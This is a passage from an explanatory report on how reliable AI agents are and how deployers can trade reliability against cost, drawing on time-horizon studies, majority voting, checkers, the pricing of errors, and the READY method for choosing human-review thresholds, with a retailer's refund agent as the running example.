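Another explanation is that agents become less likely to fail the further they get into a task. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying lifetimes, in which the chance of success on a task of length *t* is exp(−(*t*/*s*)ᵏ). The constant *s* sets the time scale. The risk of failure is constant if *k* is 1 and falls with time if *k* is below 1. Hamilton found *k* below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people.

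This persuaded Ord to withdraw the idea of a constant hazard rate in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Even so, with *k* at 0.6, the 80% horizon of Opus 4.5 would be 44 minutes instead of 27. Ord was puzzled that Hamilton's estimate of *k* for Opus 4.5 was similar to those for other agents.

Zhao (2026) shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a curve of this kind can't establish that the risk falls within a task. In the example with hard and easy tasks, the agent fails most of the hard ones early, so its later record comes mostly from easy ones and the risk only appears to fall. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

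Repeated runs provide a better test of whether the risk of failure stays constant during a task. If it does, an agent is as likely to succeed twice on one task as to succeed once on a task twice as long with the same difficulty per minute. Requiring two successes out of two should therefore halve the 50% horizon. If the risk falls during a task, the horizon should shrink by more than half. Zhao's estimates imply that for a typical leading model it shrinks by a factor of only about 1.3 on METR's original tasks and 1.4 on the later set. No model showed clear evidence of a falling risk.

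For five leading models on the original tasks, the results suggest that the risk of failure rises. They could also mean tasks become harder for agents faster than they become longer for people. The result is fragile, since it disappears on the later set of tasks if Zhao keeps only those that METR actually timed people doing. Faults shared between runs could also make their outcomes agree more than they should.

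The shape of the curve matters most to deployers who need high reliability. Three curves that pass through the two measured points for Opus 4.5 give very different 99% horizons: about a minute for the mixture of hard and easy tasks, seven seconds for METR's type of curve, and between two and three seconds for a Weibull curve. METR publishes no 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the estimate.

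### Recovery, checkpoints and self-checking

These calculations are too pessimistic if an agent can correct its mistakes. If an agent that fails on 1% of steps notices and corrects half of its errors, its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 61%. If it corrects nine in ten, its chance rises to 90%. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in time horizons mainly to agents becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes.

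Checkpoints can have a similar effect. Suppose a test after every ten steps detects any error, and the agent then repeats those ten steps once. Each ten-step block succeeds 90.4% of the time on the first attempt and 99.1% of the time within two attempts, so all ten blocks succeed 91% of the time. This assumes that the test is perfect and that the second attempt is independent of the first. An agent that misreads the refund rule will probably misread it again, and may approve its own mistake if asked to check it. Comparing its work with the order database would be a better test. The test also has to happen before the payment, because the agent can't recover money sent to the wrong person by repeating the step.

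### What "Beyond pass@1" found

METR's tasks come mostly from software and related fields. *Beyond pass@1* covers 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, divided into four groups by the estimated time a person would need: up to five minutes, five to 30 minutes, 30 minutes to two hours, and more than two hours. Ten open-weight models attempted each task three times with each of two scaffolds, producing 23,392 completed runs.

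With the simpler scaffold, the average success rate was 76% on the shortest tasks, then 60%, 51% and 52% as tasks got longer. The size of the drop depended heavily on the type of work. When completed subtasks earned partial credit, the software engineering score fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while the document processing score fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for a software task of the same length.

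Model rankings on the shortest and longest tasks were similar, with a correlation of about 0.8, and the same four models led both. Some models changed places, however. GLM-4.5 Air fell from first on the shortest tasks, where it scored 94.9%, to fourth on the longest, where it scored 66.7%. Mistral Small 3.2 rose from eighth to fifth. Qwen3 30B and Llama 3.3 70B were almost level on the shortest tasks, at 75.8% and 74.7%, but scored 34.3% and 54.5% on the longest. A deployer who compared those two only on short tasks could easily choose the worse one for long tasks.

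*Beyond pass@1* also claims that success falls faster than *p*ⁿ predicts, because one error leads to others. Its own figures mostly contradict this, since eight of the ten models beat the *p*⁴ success rate predicted by treating a task in the third group as equivalent to four short ones. The explanation is also doubtful, because under *p*ⁿ the first error already makes the task fail, so any errors it causes can't lower the success rate further.

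Two of its measures are less informative than they seem. The variance amplification factor divides the variation in success on longer tasks by the variation on shorter ones. It is highest for the four best models, largely because they succeed on nearly all the shorter tasks and so vary little there. The meltdown onset point is meant to detect when an agent's behaviour becomes incoherent, but the threshold is roughly four different tools in five calls. It can therefore flag competent work, and it would miss an agent stuck repeating one call. This may be why DeepSeek V3, one of the best models on the longest tasks, had the highest "meltdown" rate on them, at 19%.

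The second scaffold let agents keep notes, which went into the model's instructions at every step. It did not improve any model's partial-credit score on the two groups of longer tasks, and it lowered one model's score by 0.14. *Beyond pass@1* recommends splitting long tasks into short ones, and estimates that this would raise DeepSeek V3's success rate on the longest tasks from 79.8% to 92.9%, its rate on short tasks. But if a long task became four short ones that all had to succeed, the rate would be 0.929⁴, or about 74%, so splitting helps only if something catches and repairs errors before the next part begins.

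### What a time horizon tells a deployer

Time horizons are most useful for comparing models and tracking progress, but the longest estimates are very uncertain. METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from five to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

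METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports second-hand, citing The Information, that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The models did worse on work that needed judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

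METR's tasks also leave out many complications of ordinary work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* cites METR's own list of differences: software can score every task, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely limited, and few tasks carry heavy penalties for mistakes. A refund agent, by contrast, deals with customers who may be confused or dishonest. The people METR timed were new to each task, so an employee who knows the retailer's systems might do an "eight-hour" task much faster.

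TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that in October 2026 OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human intervention, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour ones. A constant failure rate would predict about 21% for the longer group, so here too success falls more slowly with length than Ord's first model implies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates that the 80% horizon on such work is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, compared with four hours for Claude Mythos Preview on METR's tasks. The size of this gap is uncertain because the 16-minute figure includes Naam's own adjustments and the companies' tasks and standards differ from METR's.

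A 50% success rate is rarely good enough for real work. Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a graph based on a 50% success rate doesn't measure reliable performance. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace, but the retailer can't tell from that how long a request can be before the agent's success rate falls below 98%. It can use its own records to check how long staff take on each kind of request and compare the agent's success rates on short and long ones. It could then give the longest disputes to staff, or limit how many steps the agent takes before a person intervenes.

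## Can reliability be traded against cost, speed or autonomy?

A retailer whose agent gets 90% of refund requests right can usually raise that figure by running the agent several times on each request, adding a checker, using a stronger model, allowing more time for reasoning, or keeping the hardest requests for staff. These measures add expense, take more time or reduce the agent's autonomy. In this section, reliability means the share of requests that the whole system gets right, including any repeated runs, checks and work by staff.

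Some people would decide how much to spend on reliability by putting a price on errors and choosing the option with the lowest total cost. Others would set a minimum level of reliability and refuse to go below it, however much money that would save.

### Repeated runs and voting

The retailer could run the agent three times on each request and take the majority decision. If each run fails 10% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is wrong only when at least two runs fail, which has a probability of 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. Weekly errors would fall from 100 to 28.

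Three runs of one agent probably don't fail independently. Suppose half of each run's failures have a cause that affects all three runs, such as an ambiguous sentence in the refund rules. The vote always fails on those requests, which make up 5% of the total. On the other 95%, each run fails about 5.3% of the time and the majority vote fails about 0.8% of the time. Overall, the vote gets 94.2% of requests right, which leaves 58 errors a week, and adding more runs can't raise its accuracy above 95%.

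*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) measures this loss by redundancy effectiveness, the share of the gain expected if failures were independent that voting actually delivers. Here voting delivered 4.2 of the expected 7.2 percentage points, or 59%.

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026), a mathematical study of when several agents do better than one, shows that as the number of votes grows, the failure rate approaches the share of tasks on which a single run fails more than half the time. This happens because voting makes the agent's more likely result on each task even more likely. Three votes raise a 60% chance of success to 65%, but lower a 40% chance to 35%. They therefore give the full 7.2-point gain to the erratic agent, which has a 90% chance on every request, but don't help the steady agent, which always fails on the same 10% of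 requests.

Shared failures can be very common. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports on 18,000 missions in which one agent handed its work to another. When both agents used the same small model from Mistral, both failed on 90.0% of the missions on which at least one failed. With that much overlap, a second copy of the refund agent would be right on only about five of the 100 requests that the first got wrong. Using a different model for the second agent reduced the overlap significantly, but choosing one from a different company made no clear further difference. The 90% figure may not apply to other models, and some errors may have passed from the first agent to the second in the handoff.

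More copies don't help much when failures overlap like this. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a formula for how much the average of many votes varies when the votes are correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, 100 runs reduce random variation no more than two independent runs would. At the correlation of 0.92 that Bhardwaj and colleagues measured, no number of copies reduces it more than about 1.1 independent runs would.

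When different models vote, weak models can outvote a strong one. In *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026), three models read web pages about chemicals and listed the official hazard statements for each. On the seven substances with more than one statement, GPT-5-mini made no mistakes in 70 runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed in 7 of 69, and the much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B failed in 30 of 70. The majority vote failed once in 70, far less often than the two weaker models. The experiment covered only nine substances, too few to establish that the vote was worse than GPT-5-mini. Voting is most useful to a deployer who doesn't know which model is best.

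All of Gemini's failures concerned a single substance, so running Gemini three times would mostly have reproduced the same mistake.

The step that combines the votes can also fail. A program that compares three refund decisions might treat a cash refund and a store credit of the same amount as the same answer. Tunctürk and colleagues calculate that if the voting step failed on 5% of cases, the system's estimated failure rate would rise from 4–6% to 8–11%, close to that of Gemini alone. Combining votes in layers also loses information. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) gives a formula by which nine independent votes, each wrong 10% of the time, produce a wrong majority 0.09% of the time. If the votes are split among three group leaders who each pass on only their group's majority, the error rate rises to 0.23%.

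Tunctürk and colleagues suggest sending a request to a person when runs disagree, but they did not test this. In the example with half the failures shared, the three runs would disagree on about 142 requests a week. If staff took all of these and got 98% right, weekly errors would fall only from 58 to 53, because the three runs agree on nearly all the remaining errors.

Running every request three times is also wasteful if most are easy. *HACO* (Li and Du, 2026) describes a system that adds agents to a step until the estimated chance that at least one succeeds reaches a target. If each agent's chance of success is cautiously estimated at 70%, one agent is enough for a 70% target, but a 95% target takes three. On a benchmark of chart-drawing tasks, raising the target from 70% to 95% cut failed steps from 1.87% to 0.17% and raised the average score from 53.8 to 58.9, but used more tokens. However,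 the estimate assumes that agents fail independently, and Li and Du simulated or deliberately caused most of the failures. A failed step also appears to mean one that no agent completed, so we can learn little from this result about confident wrong answers.

### Checkers, stronger models and more time

A checker is a second agent or program that accepts or rejects each decision before it takes effect. Suppose it rejects 80 of the refund agent's 100 wrong decisions and 45 of its 900 correct ones, and an employee who is right 98% of the time handles the 125 rejected requests. About 23 errors remain, so nearly 98% of requests are decided correctly. If the checker is a copy of the agent and shares as many failures as Bhardwaj and colleagues found, it will reject only about five of the 100 wrong decisions. Pan and colleagues argue that an extra stage helps only if it adds independent evidence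 or performs a meaningful check.

Stronger models cost more per case and may respond more slowly. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025) compared six models on difficult mathematics problems. If waiting cost nothing, models with extended reasoning were more economical when an error cost more than one cent. That threshold rose to $10 when waiting cost $10 a minute.

They also tested cascades, in which a small model answers first and passes a question to a larger one when its confidence is low. Using the large model for everything was usually cheaper overall once an error cost as little as ten cents. One cascade, however, beat the large model alone at error costs of up to $10,000. Its small model performed poorly by itself but was good at detecting its own uncertainty. The tests used models from 2025 or earlier answering single questions, so the dollar thresholds won't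 match those for current agents.

The benefit of more computation eventually levels off. *Toward Reliable Design of LLM-Enabled Agentic Workflows* (Yang and Zhu, 2026) uses a mathematical model in which each extra token an agent may write removes a constant fraction of one part of its risk of failure. In its invented example, five agents work in sequence and share 12,000 tokens. Leaving aside failures in the agents' internal reasoning, their combined reliability is about 61% with equal shares and 74% with the best division, which favours the agents that improve most slowly. Doubling the tokens would raise this to 98%, and another 12,000 would add less than two points.

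That curve approaches 100% as spending increases, which is probably too optimistic. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* instead assumes that the failure rate has a floor. In one of its examples, an agent fails 16% of the time on a standard budget, and its failure rate never drops below 8%, however long it thinks. Voting across runs can then beat that floor if the runs fail together on fewer than 8% of tasks.

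More elaborate software doesn't guarantee better results. *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* (Salman, Halgamuge and Susnjak, 2026) compared two agents, OpenClaw and the lighter NanoBot, on 100 tasks. OpenClaw fully completed 31% and NanoBot 25%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On a set of 23 tasks measured in more detail, each agent completed 26%, but OpenClaw typically took three times as long and used 19 times as much memory. The records for the 100-task test don't fully identify the models and settings, so they can't show what caused any difference.

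Speed and money are partly interchangeable. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) points out that votes run in parallel cost more money but take roughly as long as one vote. But a checker has to wait for the agent's decision, and a person may not reach the request until the next day. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) warns that a system near capacity may cope with a surge by shortening the material it reads or switching off a checker. The retailer could then lose reliability in its busiest week without anyone having chosen that trade-off.

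Finally, the retailer can reduce what the agent does by itself. Abbas and colleagues suggest that a support agent might draft a refund but need a separate check before issuing it. The retailer could also give all 200 weekly disputes to staff. With the agent right on 95% of simple returns and staff right on 98% of disputes, 956 of 1,000 requests would be handled correctly, instead of 900.

Zellinger, Liu and Thomson (2025), in *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention*, tested a similar exchange by letting the smaller models in a cascade decline questions. Across six benchmarks, the cascades declined 4.1% more often, cost 13.0% less and had a 5.0% lower error rate. A deployer would also need to include the cost of having somebody answer the declined questions.

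### The case for pricing errors

Choosing between all these measures is simplest if everything is given a price in money. Zellinger and Thomson add up the costs of computation, waiting, any error, and declining to answer. They price an error at the amount the deployer would pay to avoid it.

Suppose the agent costs $0.50 a request and is right 90% of the time, while an employee costs $8 and is right 98% of the time. If an error costs *E*, the expected cost of a request is $0.50 + 0.10*E* with the agent and $8 + 0.02*E* with the employee. The two are equal when

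*E* = (8 − 0.50) ÷ (0.10 − 0.02) = $93.75

The agent is cheaper if an error costs less than about $94, and the employee is cheaper above that. The table shows how this break-even point moves when one figure changes.

| Change | Break-even cost of an error |
|---|---|
| None | $94 |
| Agent costs $1 instead of $0.50 | $88 |
| Employee costs $4 instead of $8 | $44 |
| Employee is right 95% of the time | $150 |
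| Agent is right 95% of the time | $250 |
| Agent is right 97% of the time | $750 |

Doubling the agent's price moves the break-even point by only $6, while halving its error rate moves it by $156. Zellinger and Thomson similarly conclude that errors usually cost far more than computation, so deployers should typically choose the most capable model available. The break-even comparison also assumes that an agent's error costs as much as a person's. If it costs twice as much, perhaps because it goes unnoticed for longer, the employee becomes the better choice once a person's error costs $42.

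The break-even of $94 is also an average over two different kinds of request. The agent gets 30% of disputes wrong, so employees are worth paying for there once an error costs $27. It gets only 5% of simple returns wrong, so employees are worth paying for on those only when an error costs more than $250. If an error costs $60, the retailer should therefore give disputes to employees and simple returns to the agent, even though going by the overall break-even would mean using the agent for everything.

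The same arithmetic applies to voting. Three runs cost an extra $1 per request. Voting breaks even when an error costs $24 if half the failures are shared, or $14 if the failures are independent.

Choosing the system with the lowest cost per correct result can be a mistake. Abbas and colleagues compare a system that gets 20% of requests right at $0.01 per request with one that gets 90% right at $0.10 per request. The first costs $0.05 per correct result and the second $0.11. But if each correct result is worth $1, the first yields a net value of $0.19 per request and the second $0.80.

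The cost of an error is the hardest figure to find. Zellinger and Thomson put it at about $1,000 for a medical diagnosis, although their published calculation gives $333. They multiply a typical malpractice payout by the chance that an error leads to a lawsuit, so their estimate excludes harm to patients who never sue.

### The case for a fixed minimum

Those who favour a minimum standard doubt that a sum of this kind can include everything that matters. One difficulty is tail risk, because a few failures can dominate the total. Pan and colleagues note that most agent failures are harmless but some are catastrophic. Rabanser and colleagues, who would not accept any decline in safety, suggest that an organisation could require minimum levels of consistency and safety before it moves an agent from a pilot into production. They also want these minimums to rise with the agent's autonomy.

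Even rare errors recur when an agent also handles many requests. At 1,000 requests a week, a failure with a one in 10,000 chance per request will happen about five times a year. Failures may also happen together. If a rule change leads the agent to misjudge all 200 of a week's disputes, the retailer might lose many customers at once.

The losses from an agent's errors may fall on people who had no part in the decision to accept a less reliable agent. A customer who is wrongly refused a refund loses money, and the retailer keeps it. If she doesn't complain, the retailer's accounts show a saving. A retailer that used those accounts to estimate the cost of errors would favour an agent that refuses too many refunds.

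Error rates are uncertain too, especially for rare failures. If an agent completes 1,000 representative tests without a severe failure, the retailer can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 0.3%. If such a failure costs $100,000, the expected loss per request could be as high as $300, or only ten cents if the true rate is one in a million. Both rates are consistent with the test result, but the choice between the agent and an employee depends on the true rate.

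Uncertainty about ordinary errors is less of an obstacle. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) proposes that a cautious organisation adopt a language model only if the probability of a positive return exceeds a level it has chosen beforehand. Suppose the retailer finds 20 errors in 200 test requests. The agent's true error rate probably lies between 7% and 15%, which puts the break-even cost of an error between about $58 and $150. The retailer can therefore choose the agent without more tests if an error costs $30, but needs more tests if an error costs $100.

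### Measuring the worst cases

A deployer can include the worst losses in the calculation directly, using two measures from finance that *Agentic Trading* (2026) defines. Value at Risk is the loss at the boundary of the worst cases, for example the worst 1%. Conditional Value at Risk (CVaR) is the average loss beyond that boundary.

Two hypothetical refund agents each handle 1,000 requests. Agent A makes 100 errors that cost $40 each. Agent B makes ten errors, of which nine cost $100 each and one costs $3,100. Both lose $4,000, so their expected cost per request is the same even though B is far more accurate.

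| Average loss per request | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| All requests | $4 | $4 |
| Worst 10% (100 requests) | $40 | $40 |
| Worst 1% (10 requests) | $40 | $400 |
| Worst 0.1% (1 request) | $40 | $3,100 |

CVaR at the 1% level shows the difference between the agents, but at the 10% level it doesn't. Agent B's Value at Risk at the 1% level would be $100 even if the largest loss were $3 million.

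The result therefore depends largely on the chosen level, and there is no general rule for choosing it. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) calls this a nontrivial calibration problem in any use of CVaR. Chatrath and colleagues want deployers to fix the level, the definition of loss and the largest acceptable CVaR before seeing the test results. Otherwise the retailer could pick the 10% level after seeing that Agent B passes at that level. They also require the upper end of the statistical estimate to stay within the limit, because the estimate rests on very few cases. In a test of 500 requests, the worst 1% is five requests.

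Some developers design an agent's controls to limit rare, severe failures. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) reports a method that constrains risk across the steps of a workflow. The method greatly reduced the highest risk scores with four different language models. The scores all came from one method of rating risk, so the result depends on whether that method detects the failures a deployer would care about.

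### A minimum is also a choice

Defenders of pricing reply that industries known for strict safety also accept some failures. Rabanser and colleagues report that aviation certification aims for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. At exactly that rate, a fleet that flew ten million hours a year would have one such failure a century on average. For nuclear power, they describe probabilistic risk assessment, a method for estimating how often each kind of failure will happen and how it would affect health and the economy. Neither industry demands a failure rate of zero, and whoever decided what rate was acceptable presumably considered what was achievable and affordable.

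According to Zellinger and Thomson, under suitable conditions, the cheapest system that satisfies a limit on errors also has the lowest total cost at some price per error. Setting a minimum reliability therefore implies a price per error, even if nobody states one. A retailer that replaces the agent with employees to get from 90% to 98% spends $7,500 more a week to avoid 80 errors, which makes sense only if an error costs at least $94. If the true cost is $30, including everything its customers lose, the retailer could spend the money better elsewhere.

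This shows that a minimum needs a justification, but the two approaches still differ in practice. The link holds only if the deployer knows the error rates and the losses, and the case for a minimum is strongest when the deployer doesn't know them. The approaches also respond differently when costs change. If an employee's cost doubles to $16 a request, the break-even price of an error rises from $94 to $194. A retailer that prices errors will then give more work to the agent and accept more mistakes, while a retailer with a minimum will keep the same reliability and pay more.

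Aviation also differs from the refund business in how it supports its target. Testing alone could not demonstrate a rate of one failure in a billion hours, since that would take about three billion hours without a failure. According to Rabanser and colleagues, aviation instead demands more rigorous work as the possible harm increases, and sorts failures by severity so that the worst are the rarest. An AI deployer that copied the target without the engineering behind it could not know whether it had met that target.

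### When each approach works

Abbas and colleagues combine the two. They price failures that have a defensible cost in money, such as a refund issued in error. For failures too serious to price, such as disclosing sensitive personal data, they set a maximum probability. A deployer discards every system that exceeds a maximum, then chooses the remaining system with the highest net value. The difficulty is deciding which failures to price and which to limit. For the retailer, that depends on whether staff can undo an error, whether anyone would notice it, whether the loss has a limit, and who bears it.

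| Error | Can staff undo it? | Would anyone notice? | Is the loss limited? | Who bears it? | Better approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 refund paid a day late | Seldom worth trying | Yes, in an audit | Yes | Retailer | Price |
| $30 refund wrongly refused | Yes, after a complaint | Often not | Yes | Customer | Minimum, or a price that includes the customer's loss |
| Large payment to a fraudster | Probably not | Perhaps too late | Only if payments have a cap | Retailer | Cap, then price |
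| Customer's address sent to a stranger | No | Often not | No | Customer | Minimum |

The late refund is an ordinary business cost. The retailer pays for it, can count how often it happens, and will never lose more than the price of the goods. A minimum reliability for refunds would only force the retailer to spend more on prevention than the errors cost. The disclosed address does need a minimum, because the harm falls on the customer, the retailer can't count how often it happens, and the loss has no fixed limit. The customer also has no say in how much risk the retailer takes to save money.

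Visibility matters because the retailer can correct a wrong price only if it finds out about the errors. To find wrongly refused refunds, it could have staff re-examine a random sample of refusals each week. It could then estimate how often these errors occur and compensate the customers it found, and it would have a reasonable basis for a price.

Limits on the agent's autonomy can also cap a loss that would otherwise be too large to price. If the payment system enforces the $500 limit, a fraudulent payment can cost at most $500 unless a supervisor approves a larger one. A fraudster could still obtain many smaller payments, so the retailer would need a daily limit as well. With a daily limit of $5,000, the retailer knows the most it could lose in a day and can weigh that against the wages of having staff approve every refund.

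## How is it decided whether an agent is ready for a given task?

A retailer that has set a reliability target for its refund agent still has to find out whether the agent can meet it, and how many requests staff would have to check each week. This requires a test that uses the retailer's own requests and takes account of its own staff. A public benchmark score isn't enough, because it measures how the agent performs alone on other people's tasks.

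Chatrath and colleagues propose a procedure for such a test, called READY (Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment). A pass applies to an agent doing a particular task under a particular oversight policy, not to the agent alone, so reliability here means the share of cases that are correct after review.

### The steps of the READY method

The deployer first defines success. For each run, an evaluator records facts such as whether the refund was correct and whether the agent verified the customer's identity. A rule fixed in advance then determines from those facts whether the run succeeded. The deployer also states its reliability target, what a review costs, and which kinds of oversight policy it would consider.

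Next, the agent works alone on a sample of cases that represents the real workload. The deployer saves a full record of each run, including the agent's stated confidence and whether it succeeded.

The deployer then divides the cases into two sets and uses one of them, the development set, to look for the cheapest adequate oversight policy. The simplest kind, confidence-based routing, sends a case to a person whenever the agent's confidence falls below a threshold. The review happens after the agent has finished, so changing the threshold doesn't affect what the agent did, and the deployer can try hundreds of thresholds on the same saved runs. If staff could step in while the agent was working, each policy would need fresh runs or a simulation. Chatrath and colleagues describe that kind of policy but have not tested it.

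For a given threshold, the reliability of the agent and its reviewers together is

*R* = *c* · *a* + (1 − *c*) · *h*

where *c* is the share of cases accepted without review, *a* is the agent's accuracy on those cases, and *h* is review success, the share of reviewed cases that end up right. If every review costs the same, the cheapest policy that reaches the target is the one with the fewest reviews.

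Finally, the deployer freezes the policy and tests it on the held-out set, the cases that played no part in choosing it. This test is needed because a threshold that barely reaches the target on the development set may have been chosen because those cases happened to suit it. The policy passes only if the lower 95% confidence bound on its held-out performance reaches the target, so an estimate just above the target isn't enough. If the policy fails, the deployer can't adjust it and retest it on the same cases, since they would no longer be unseen.

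This kind of luck matters a great deal in practice. Chatrath and colleagues tested 496 combinations of agent and target. Only 46% of the policies passed on the held-out set when the thresholds were chosen to just reach the target on the development set, but 95% passed when the thresholds had to exceed the target there by five percentage points.

### Two refund agents with the same accuracy

Suppose the retailer wants 97% of refund requests handled correctly, and its staff are right on 98% of the requests they review. It is choosing between two agents that are each right on 90% of requests.

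One agent has informative confidence scores. If staff review the 15% of requests with the lowest confidence, the agent is right on 97% of the rest:

0.85 × 0.97 + 0.15 × 0.98 = 97.15%

The other agent's scores carry no information, so it is right on 90% of the requests it handles alone, wherever the retailer sets the threshold. To reach the target, staff have to review 87.5% of all requests:

0.125 × 0.90 + 0.875 × 0.98 = 97%

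At two minutes a check, the agent with informative scores needs five hours of review a week and the other needs 29.

If the retailer knows which requests are difficult, it can review fewer than 87.5% of them without better scores. Suppose the second agent, like the original refund agent, gets 70% of disputes and 95% of simple returns right. If staff review all 200 disputes and about 467 of the 800 simple returns, overall accuracy reaches 97% with 667 reviews instead of 875.

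Both plans depend heavily on the staff. The plan with 15% review misses the target if review success drops below 97%, and the plan with 87.5% review misses it if review success drops at all.

A single figure for review success also doesn't show how hard the reviewers' job is. With informative scores, about half of the 150 requests that reach staff are wrong, so staff have to correct 96% of the errors for 98% of the requests to end up right. With uninformative scores, only a tenth of the 875 requests that reach staff are wrong, so correcting 80% of the errors is enough. Both figures assume that staff never spoil a correct decision. If staff correct 80% of errors under either plan, the agent with informative scores ends up at 96% and fails, while the other reaches 97%. A retailer that measured review success on a random sample of requests could therefore badly misjudge how staff would do on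 requests with many more errors. Chatrath and colleagues acknowledge that review success may vary with the threshold, because the cases that reach reviewers tend to be harder, but they treat it as constant in their trial.

### The trial on clinical audits

Chatrath and colleagues gave 16 agents the same 750 audit questions about hospital patients. One question was whether a patient in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. To answer, an agent had to find the patient's normal level of creatinine (a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail), find out when the scan took place, compare later measurements with the clinical standard and cite its evidence. It could answer yes, no, or one of two kinds of "indeterminate", and it had to state its confidence. The researchers used half the cases to choose each agent's threshold and the other half to test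 it.

The agents' confidence was only moderately useful for telling successes from failures. Its discrimination ranged from 0.56 to 0.71, where guessing would score 0.5. The refund agent with informative scores would score about 0.83, higher than any agent in the trial. Discrimination was almost unrelated to accuracy, so a deployer can't assume that the most accurate agent is the best at flagging its own mistakes.

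GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate but needed very different amounts of review at a 76% target, because Sonnet 5's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones somewhat better. The table shows how the size of Sonnet 5's advantage depends on the assumptions.

| Share of cases that needed review | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Target of 71% | 12.5% (failed the test) | 12.0% |
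| Target of 76% | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Target of 80% | 59.2% | 41.6% |
| Target of 76%, reviewers right on 80% of cases | 68.8% | 41.6% |
| Target of 76%, reviewers always right | 27.2% | 25.6% |
| Target of 76%, sound procedure also required | 46.9% | 41.6% |

Except where the table gives another figure, Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers are right on 90% of cases. No clinician reviewed a case in the trial. This assumption matters more than the choice between the two agents. With perfect reviewers, the agents need almost the same amount of review, but with reviewers who are right 80% of the time, GPT-5.4 needs nearly two-thirds more than Sonnet 5. Experiments with real reviewers suggest that a fixed 90% may not be a safe assumption. READY also reports the lowest rate of correct reviews at which a policy would still pass, which was 68% for Sonnet 5 and 81% for GPT-5.4. A hospital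 could measure how often its own clinicians are right and compare the result with these figures.

Fifteen of the 16 agents qualified at the 76% target, but one of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did so only by sending every case to a person. It stated only about five different levels of confidence, so few thresholds were available, and no other threshold met the requirement. Its 90% reliability was therefore just that of the assumed reviewers. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, had one of the highest accuracies, 75.7%, but failed because its policy sent only 10.9% of cases to reviewers. On the held-out cases its estimated reliability was 76.2%, just above the target, but the lower bound was 72.5%. Even perfect reviewers would have seen too few cases to make up the difference.

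A target of 76% is very low. At that rate the retailer would make 240 wrong decisions a week, and three of the agents already came within half a point of it without any review. At a target of 85%, every agent needed review of more than 90% of cases, largely because the extra five points raised the requirement on the development set to 90%. That was exactly what the reviewers were assumed to achieve, so the agents had almost no room to contribute. Even so, the trial offers no evidence that these agents would save much labour at the levels of reliability a hospital would probably want.

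The result also depends on how success is defined. About 22% of runs contained a serious procedural fault, sometimes alongside a correct answer. When Chatrath and colleagues counted those runs as failures, the average share of cases needing review, across all agents and targets, rose from 53% to 70%. At the 76% target, the share for two of Google's agents rose from about 38% to 100%. The study's text describes GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 as undeployable under this definition, but its results show that both qualify, with 46.9% and 41.6% of cases needing review.

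A simpler rule did about as well as relying on the agent's confidence alone. Chatrath and colleagues tried sending every "indeterminate" answer to a reviewer, whatever the agent's confidence, and applying the confidence threshold only to yes and no answers. This required review of 48.9% of cases on average, compared with 53.0% for confidence alone, although they had expected it to waste reviewers' time. The rule worked because indeterminate answers were right only 49% of the time, compared with 76% for definite ones. It would stop working well if indeterminate answers became more accurate, and the rule gives no way to detect that change. Still, the result suggests that a retailer should test simple rules, such as reviewing all disputes, before it relies on an agent's stated confidence.

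Most of the researchers behind READY work at Scale AI, which sells data and evaluation services to organisations that build and use AI, so the company stands to gain if deployers come to see this kind of testing as necessary. Some of them also built the audit benchmark. But they published the result about indeterminate answers even though it went against their expectations. They also reported that Qwen 3.7 Plus needed far more review than MiniMax M3 at the 76% target (61.9% against 33.9%). The two were equally accurate and Qwen had better discrimination, but Qwen's available thresholds were too far apart. The arithmetic behind READY doesn't depend on the trial. The trial provides evidence that equally accurate agents can need different amounts of review, but it is a much weaker guide to how much review any given deployer would need.

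### How many test cases are enough?

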